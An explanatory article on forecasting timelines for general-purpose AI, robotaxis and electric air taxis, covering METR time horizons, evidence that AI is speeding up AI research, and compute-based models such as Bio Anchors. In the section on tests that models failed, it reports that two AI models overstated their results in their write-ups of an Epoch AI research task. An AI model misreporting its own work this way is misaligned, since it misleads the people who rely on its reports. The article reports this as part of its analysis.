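# Timelines for general-purpose AI, self-driving cars and electric vertical aircraft

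## Three technologies and what deployment at scale means

Working versions of general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), driverless cars and electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft (eVTOLs) exist today, and their developers expect them to change work and transport. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a limited number of cities, but no air taxi company sells tickets to the general public. People have forecast the arrival of all three technologies for a decade or more. Their dates often look comparable but aren't, because some forecasters mean a first flight while others mean a fleet.

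### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of cognitive work, rather than one task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. The familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Trained on very large amounts of text, these models can write, translate, answer questions and operate other software. Anyone can already buy access to such systems, so forecasts are usually about a stronger form called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work.

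Definitions of AGI differ mainly in which people they compare AI with, and on which tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that outdoing randomly selected people is a weak test, since employers hire specialists for most jobs. Todd prefers a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind that compares AI with skilled people. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of them, "expert" AGI the 90th, and superintelligent AI surpasses them all. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses tests to give AI systems a percentage score, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and its successor GPT-5 reached 57%. Such a score is good for tracking progress, but an employer could not use it to judge whether a system could do the work of the accounts department.

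A definition closer to the labour market comes from a standing survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the wording that panelists saw. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

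A system that outdid nearly every programmer and lawyer but failed at one kind of office job would not pass this test. A system could pass, though, while leaving a tenth of the tasks in each occupation to people, and it would not need to drive a car or repair a pipe. A footnote in the same publication words the test differently, requiring better than top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks and setting no cost limit. Someone who forecasts from the footnote could reasonably give a different date.

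### Driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of the human and the system. Most of the public argument is about levels 2 to 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the system is on | Who takes over when something goes wrong |
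| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | The driver, with or without warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, inside a defined area and set of conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

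A level depends on what the designers expect of the human, not on what the human actually does or how well the system drives. It applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. A driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 2 system is negligent, but the system is still Level 2. Even an excellent Level 2 system remains Level 2 as long as its maker requires someone to supervise it.

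Level 4 matters most because it is the first level at which the driver's seat can be empty. FAME's *Level 4* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines it as the level at which the system performs all of the driving and the fallback, with no expectation that a user will step in. A taxi at Level 2 or 3 still needs a paid driver. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* describes Level 5 as full-time automated driving in all conditions that a human could manage. A taxi company does not need Level 5, because it can choose its streets and suspend service in a snowstorm.

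The popular meaning of "self-driving" has moved in the same direction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that the term once meant a family car that needed no driver, aboard or remote. It now usually means a robotaxi, a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers with no driver aboard. Robotaxis can still need help from remote staff, which Level 4 allows but which costs money. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, cars belonging to Google's Waymo sent requests to confirm what to do faster than remote staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

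### Electric vertical aircraft

A helicopter relies on one or two large rotors for lift throughout the flight, while an eVTOL uses many small propellers, each with its own electric motor. In the common design, as Wisk's *What is an eVTOL?* describes it, the propellers lift the aircraft straight up, and a fixed wing takes over the lifting as the aircraft gains forward speed, so the vertical propellers can slow or stop. Some models have no wing, such as the EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless aircraft from the Chinese company EHang, which uses 16 rotors for lift throughout the flight.

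US regulators call the winged kind "powered-lift" aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes this as the first new category of aircraft in nearly 80 years. It had to write new pilot training rules because the existing ones covered airplanes and helicopters, but not aircraft that switch between flying like one and flying like the other.

If one propeller fails on an electric vertical aircraft, the others can take the load, a redundancy that Scientific American contrasts with the one or two rotors of a helicopter. Electric motors are also simpler than turbines and should need much less maintenance. But batteries limit electric aircraft to short trips, typically across a city, because fossil fuel carries up to 100 times as much energy per pound, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How Far Away Is Your Air Taxi?*. The first planned route in Dubai, from the marina to the international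 airport, should take under 10 minutes, compared with 35 by road, according to The National's *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (2026).

### Five milestones

Brooks argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people are mistaken when they assume one speed for all four. It helps to separate five milestones for each of the three technologies: a working demonstration, legal permission, first paid service, profitable service, and deployment at scale.

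A demonstration shows that a machine can do the job under conditions its makers choose, but it can be a long way from a product. Eve Air Mobility, backed by the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, has flown its prototype 73 times and covered 91% of the planned test points, according to The Rio Times' *Eve's Air Taxi Clears 91% of Test Points* (2026). None of those flights counts toward certification. The prototype lacks some of the final aircraft's systems and backups, and Eve expects the first version whose flights will count to fly in the second half of 2027.

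Regulators tend to grant permission in parts. For an aircraft, the main part is the type certificate, a regulator's approval that the design meets its safety rules, but there are also more limited permits. AVweb's *FAA Clears BETA’s ALIA eVTOL for Demonstration Flights* describes a permit that lets Beta Technologies show its aircraft to prospective operators but not run scheduled passenger service. Archer Aviation holds a similar permit that so far covers only runway takeoffs and landings, not vertical ones.

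Even a full set of certificates may not allow a company to sell tickets. EHang holds Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates for the EH216-S, and its operating ventures hold certificates to fly passengers. In August 2026, EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) said that the aircraft "is now commercially operated". Two weeks later, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reported that EHang's Hefei site was still in trial operation and had no approval to sell tickets to the public. The second account is more credible, because EHang's finance chief told investors that the start of commercial service in China was highly uncertain. In September, a company executive was still describing more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei as groundwork for future commercial operations, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*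 (闫, 2026).

A paid service can lose money for years. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai had 2,768 cars at the end of September 2026 and lost US$106 million that quarter, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*. "Profitable" can refer to a single car or to the whole company. According to an automated summary attached to IT之家's *文远知行 2026 财年前三季度归母亏损 11 亿元* (2026), the robotaxis of WeRide, another Chinese operator, covered their cost per car in Guangzhou in a quarter when the company lost 310 million yuan. Brooks expects profitability to depend on how often humans have to intervene, since a company that replaces each driver with a remote helper saves little.

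In December 2026 the three technologies stand as follows.

General-purpose AI has passed the first three milestones, and it needed nothing like a type certificate to reach the public. Whether it is profitable depends partly on whether one counts the cost of developing the next model as well as the cost of running the current one. AGI is a separate matter, and the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for it.

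Robotaxis are allowed to operate in some cities and carry paying passengers there, but they are far from providing a large share of national trips. Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. Pony.ai has a fleet of thousands but is not yet profitable.

Electric air taxis (eVTOLs) have flown in demonstrations and received some of the permissions they need. *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), from the trade publication Aviation International News, found that nobody bought a ticket for one in 2026 and that none had an FAA type certificate. Dubai plans to begin paid service with two aircraft in the second quarter of 2027.

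### Thresholds

Deployment at scale means use large enough to change the market concerned, and each market needs its own number.

AI needs separate thresholds for ability and use, because a mediocre system may be used more widely than a very capable one. For ability, the threshold is the panel's definition of AGI. For use, a reasonable threshold is that people use AI in a fifth of all US work hours, though that figure is a convention. Hours are a better measure than the number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week also counts as a user. But counting human hours misses the work that AI agents can now do unsupervised for long stretches.

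For cars, the threshold is robotaxis making 20% of US ride-hailing trips, which are booked through apps such as Uber and Lyft. At that level, robotaxis would affect fares and drivers' earnings across the country. Because the threshold is national, robotaxis could dominate one or two cities and still fall short. It also excludes private cars, which could remain almost entirely human-driven after robotaxis had passed it.

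Electric vertical aircraft have no existing market to take a share of, so the threshold has two steps. The first is certified paid passenger service, in which the public can buy a seat on an aircraft with a type certificate. Paid flights before certification don't count, though an FAA pilot program may allow some in the United States. The second step is a fleet of about a thousand aircraft in passenger service worldwide. A thousand is again only a convention, but it is far above the two aircraft in Dubai, and EHang would need about seven years to deliver that many at its pace in the second quarter of 2026, when it delivered 36. Orders don't count toward the thousand because they may not lead to deliveries. Eve, for example, lists about 2,500 aircraft in letters of intent, none of them binding.

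### How to read a forecast

Most careful forecasts give a median, the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. It is not necessarily the most likely year. The panel's experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Half of the probability therefore lies outside a span of 26 years, so quoting only the median, 2050, leaves out most of the information.

Those figures also assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, which panelists gave a median probability of 80%. (Arrival means that more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so the date is strictly that of a majority opinion.) Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to 40% (80% of 50%), and the chance by 2065 falls from 75% to 60%. The even-odds date then moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers,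 but the date does shift by several years.

A forecast can also depend on a less visible condition, that nobody slows the technology down. A calculation of how fast engineers could improve a machine depends on it unless someone adds the effects of regulators, accidents, lawsuits and public resistance. EHang had a delay in 2026 that nobody could have predicted from the performance of its own aircraft. In June, a piloted light sport aircraft had a serious accident in China. The accident had no direct connection with EHang, but regulators grew more cautious, the approval for Hefei slipped, and the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

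Company launch dates usually belong to the second kind. Uber's air taxi division expected service in 2023. After buying the division, Joby Aviation aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. Joby and Archer now aim to carry their first US passengers in 2027, and AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026) notes that this depends on further flight tests and approvals. Such a target is roughly the date service would start if every step went to plan. Steps overrun more often than they finish early, so it is safer to read the target as the early end of a range than as its middle.

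## Tests of AI ability and records of AI use

Company launch targets are plans, so forecasters who want stronger evidence look at what AI systems have already done. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

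### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model with access to software tools then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

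METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

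A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

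In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons using a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR corrected an error in its analysis in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The new estimates show about the same doubling time over the whole period but faster growth in recent years.

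| Models released since | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The method needs some tasks that the models fail, and METR is running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. As a result, the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Later figures are mostly extrapolations from other benchmarks. The writer Benjamin Todd used one to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

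It is also unclear how general the speed-up is. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, looked at four measures of AI ability and found that three sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions.

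### Test tasks and real work

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results that a program can grade. An office worker, for example, often has to find out what a client wants or rely on things that colleagues never wrote down. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work instead of running an automatic test. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who are slower than someone who knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving, with less robust data, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

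Google and OpenAI have published figures on how their own staff use AI, which allow a rough check of METR's results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results to current models gives an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. An expert who knows the project may be ten times faster than METR's contractors, but adjusting for that still leaves METR's horizon about three times as long as OpenAI's.

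Forecasts depend less on the size of this gap than on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 15 months at the fastest of METR's three rates and by less than three years at the slowest. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, and staff may have begun handing over harder work as the models improved, but it is still some of the best evidence against treating METR's trend as a trend in useful work.

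### AI's contribution to its own development

Extrapolation could also give dates that are too late, because progress may speed up if AI helps build better AI. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

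The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so some of its acceleration may have been catching up. For a forecast about AI in general, 1.4 is probably the better guide.

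METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

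In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger gain, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is an estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Uplift can be much larger than the effect on the company's progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour rather than a day still has to wait for the training run, and most ideas still fail.

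Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's report that it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, a point on which METR itself was not confident. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

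METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

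### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They can then test it on text it has not seen. The usual score, log-perplexity or "loss", is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better.

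OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.8 means 45%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

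This does not mean that AI became useful seven times as fast. Pretraining is only the first stage, and much of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came from the next, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. Yet METR measured a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and about two hours for o3. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), values loss as a research tool but makes the same objection to using it as the basis for a limit on AI progress.

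The sudden change in 2026 may also reflect a backlog. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. OpenAI likewise credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only in part, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A backlog can produce a steep improvement for a year without changing the long-run rate. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions two measurement problems: the test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the period, which may affect the comparison.

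### Tests that models failed or half-passed

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether AI can do research by itself by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that AI can invent such a method.

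The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related test by METR. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a version that people had already heavily optimised. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. On budgets up to roughly $3,000, the best AI was at least as good value as people, but on larger budgets people were better value.

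These results are consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted researchers and did not replace them. AI can save a researcher days of programming without supplying the idea for a worthwhile experiment. The failures become outdated quickly, though, because developers have since improved on the models used in both tests.

Even the effect of AI assistance is hard to measure. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's self-reports.

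METR began a follow-up with newer tools, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a selection problem. Programmers had become reluctant to work without AI, so they held back the tasks on which it would help most, and the trial probably understated the benefit. This problem makes such randomised trials harder to run as AI gets more useful. METR thought that programmers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier but could not say how much.

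### Use, profits and output

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Use at work is less common. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

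The threshold for deployment at scale is a fifth of all US work hours, and Gallup's figures suggest that the country is well short of it. Even if daily users worked with AI for all their work hours, they would account for about 16% of the total. If, perhaps more realistically, they used it for a quarter of their hours, they would account for about 4%, and less frequent users would add a little more.

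The measured economic effects are smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Time saved at one stage of work can be lost at the next. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 US and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

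### Whether economic change will keep pace with ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect this pattern. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper, distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits and organisations change their procedures, and better models do little to speed up either. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, firms and regulators also want safety evidence, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving quickly.

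The main reply is that AI is spreading unusually fast. It reaches customers through devices they already own, and firms that pay for it presumably think it is worth the price. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

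Growth like that cannot last long. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, roughly 0.1% of world output. Three more years of eightfold annual growth would take it to about $51 trillion, more than a third of world output. Growth will almost certainly slow well before that, but revenue to date doesn't show whether it will slow while AI is only a useful business tool or after AI has transformed most office work.

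The two sides disagree most about whether AI needs the rest of the economy to adopt it before it can change much. An AI company can use a new model internally on the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI ability could keep accelerating while most firms are still working out how to use the previous year's models. This would bring forward AGI much more than the date at which AI takes a fifth of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of AI use than of AI ability.

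### From a trend to a date

Extrapolating from METR's figures gives a date for when AI might reach a given level of performance on METR's own kind of test. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks 5 hours 20 minutes long about half the time. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is five doublings longer. AI would reach that length in mid-2028 at the doubling rate since 2019, in September 2027 at the rate since 2023, and in February 2027 at the rate since 2024. The choice of starting year alone moves the date by up to 17 months, before allowing for measurement error or a change in the trend.

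None of those would be a date for AGI. The expert panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but METR's tests cover only a few technical fields, and a 50% success rate is too low for most employers. Getting from month-long programming tasks to the panel's definition requires assumptions about reliability and about how skills carry over to other work that cannot be drawn from the time-horizon data.

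Adoption would be simpler to track, because researchers can ask people how many hours they work with AI. The Gallup and Census figures are counts of users and firms, not hours, so they could rise for years without showing whether AI was used in a fifth of work hours.

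## Models that calculate a date for general-purpose AI

Some forecasters supply the missing assumptions themselves and calculate a date for AGI, or for a milestone on the way to it. Their models differ a great deal in detail but share a basic method. The forecaster estimates how fast some input to AI is growing, guesses how much of it the milestone needs, and solves for the date. If the input stands at C today, grows by a factor g each year and has to reach N, the wait in years is

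T = log(N/C) / log(g)

Recent data give a reasonable idea of the growth rate g, but the required input N is mostly a guess because nobody has built the AI in question. The predicted date depends on the logarithm of N, so errors in N have a limited effect. With tenfold annual growth, a guess that is a hundred times too high makes the date only two years later. Errors in g matter more. If the input grows threefold a year rather than tenfold, the wait roughly doubles.

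### Bio Anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, used computing power as the input for forecasting when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To guess how much computation it would take to train such a model, Cotra asked how much had gone into "training" the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist. Forecasters call this forecasting model Bio Anchors, after the biological comparisons that anchor the guesses. Epoch AI summarises the comparisons as follows.

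| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations needed | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
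| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The estimates span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra thought the largest uncertainty was the horizon, which is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

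The growth trends looked easier to estimate. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

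A rough calculation comes close to that date. The most advanced model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and Astral Codex Ten elsewhere gives the median requirement as 10^35. The gap is a factor of 10^12. Cotra's growth rates multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, which closes the gap in 31 years, or in 2051. (This ignores the spending cap and the quick build-up that Cotra expected before 2025.)

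Growth has been far faster than assumed. In 2025, John Crox checked the assumptions against Epoch AI's data and found that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms were making each operation about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains increase effective computation 10.7-fold a year. With the same gap of 10^12, the calculated date moves from 2051 to about 2032.

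Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending and the price of chips were roughly right, but Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. The main evidence available was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research suggested that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems, and that matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made the obvious gains. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model received the least time.

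No one has trained a transformative model, so it is too early to say that the anchors themselves were right. The expert panel's median for AGI is 2050, the same as Cotra's earlier median, but slow growth in computing is no longer a good reason for such a date. Anyone who still expects AGI around 2050 needs another reason, such as a belief that more computation and better versions of current algorithms will not be enough. Cotra moved to 2040 in 2022 and now works at METR.

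### AI that speeds up AI research

Bio Anchors assumes that people do the research behind AI progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added the possibility that AI takes over part of the research, so the next model arrives sooner. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would take ten years. Davidson's median estimate was three years, because investment rises along the way and AI does more and more of the research.

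Economists have a standard way to write down this kind of feedback, called a semi-endogenous growth model. In a simple version,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, c is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If R stays the same, growth slows down as A rises. But if AI does the research, R rises with A. Suppose they rise in proportion: growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Whether AI research "explodes" or merely goes faster for a while therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well, and on whether researchers have enough computers to test all the new ideas.

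Adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses newer data on growth in compute and algorithms. So correcting the growth rates has moved the median at least as much as adding the feedback did.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced the forecasting model published with it. The new AI Futures Model also uses effective compute, but it sets the level needed by extrapolating from what AI systems can already do, not by comparing them with the brain.

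Its first main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives roughly when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last is "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This requires more ability than the expert panel's definition of AGI, under which AI only has to match a 90th-percentile professional.

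Since August 2026 the authors have had three ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs.

The original measure is METR's time horizon. The forecaster extends the trend and guesses how long the horizon must be before AI could replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting project, wondered in December whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, which would take almost three and a half years at a doubling time of four months.

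The shape of the curve matters even more. The forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the curve must reach infinity at some date. With a plain exponential, where the doubling time stays constant, Kokotajlo's December estimate for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they recently had.

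Revenue can also be used to estimate the date. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the authors extend that relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The authors expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

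The authors give most weight to coding uplift. It is harder to measure than a time horizon, but they find it much easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have.

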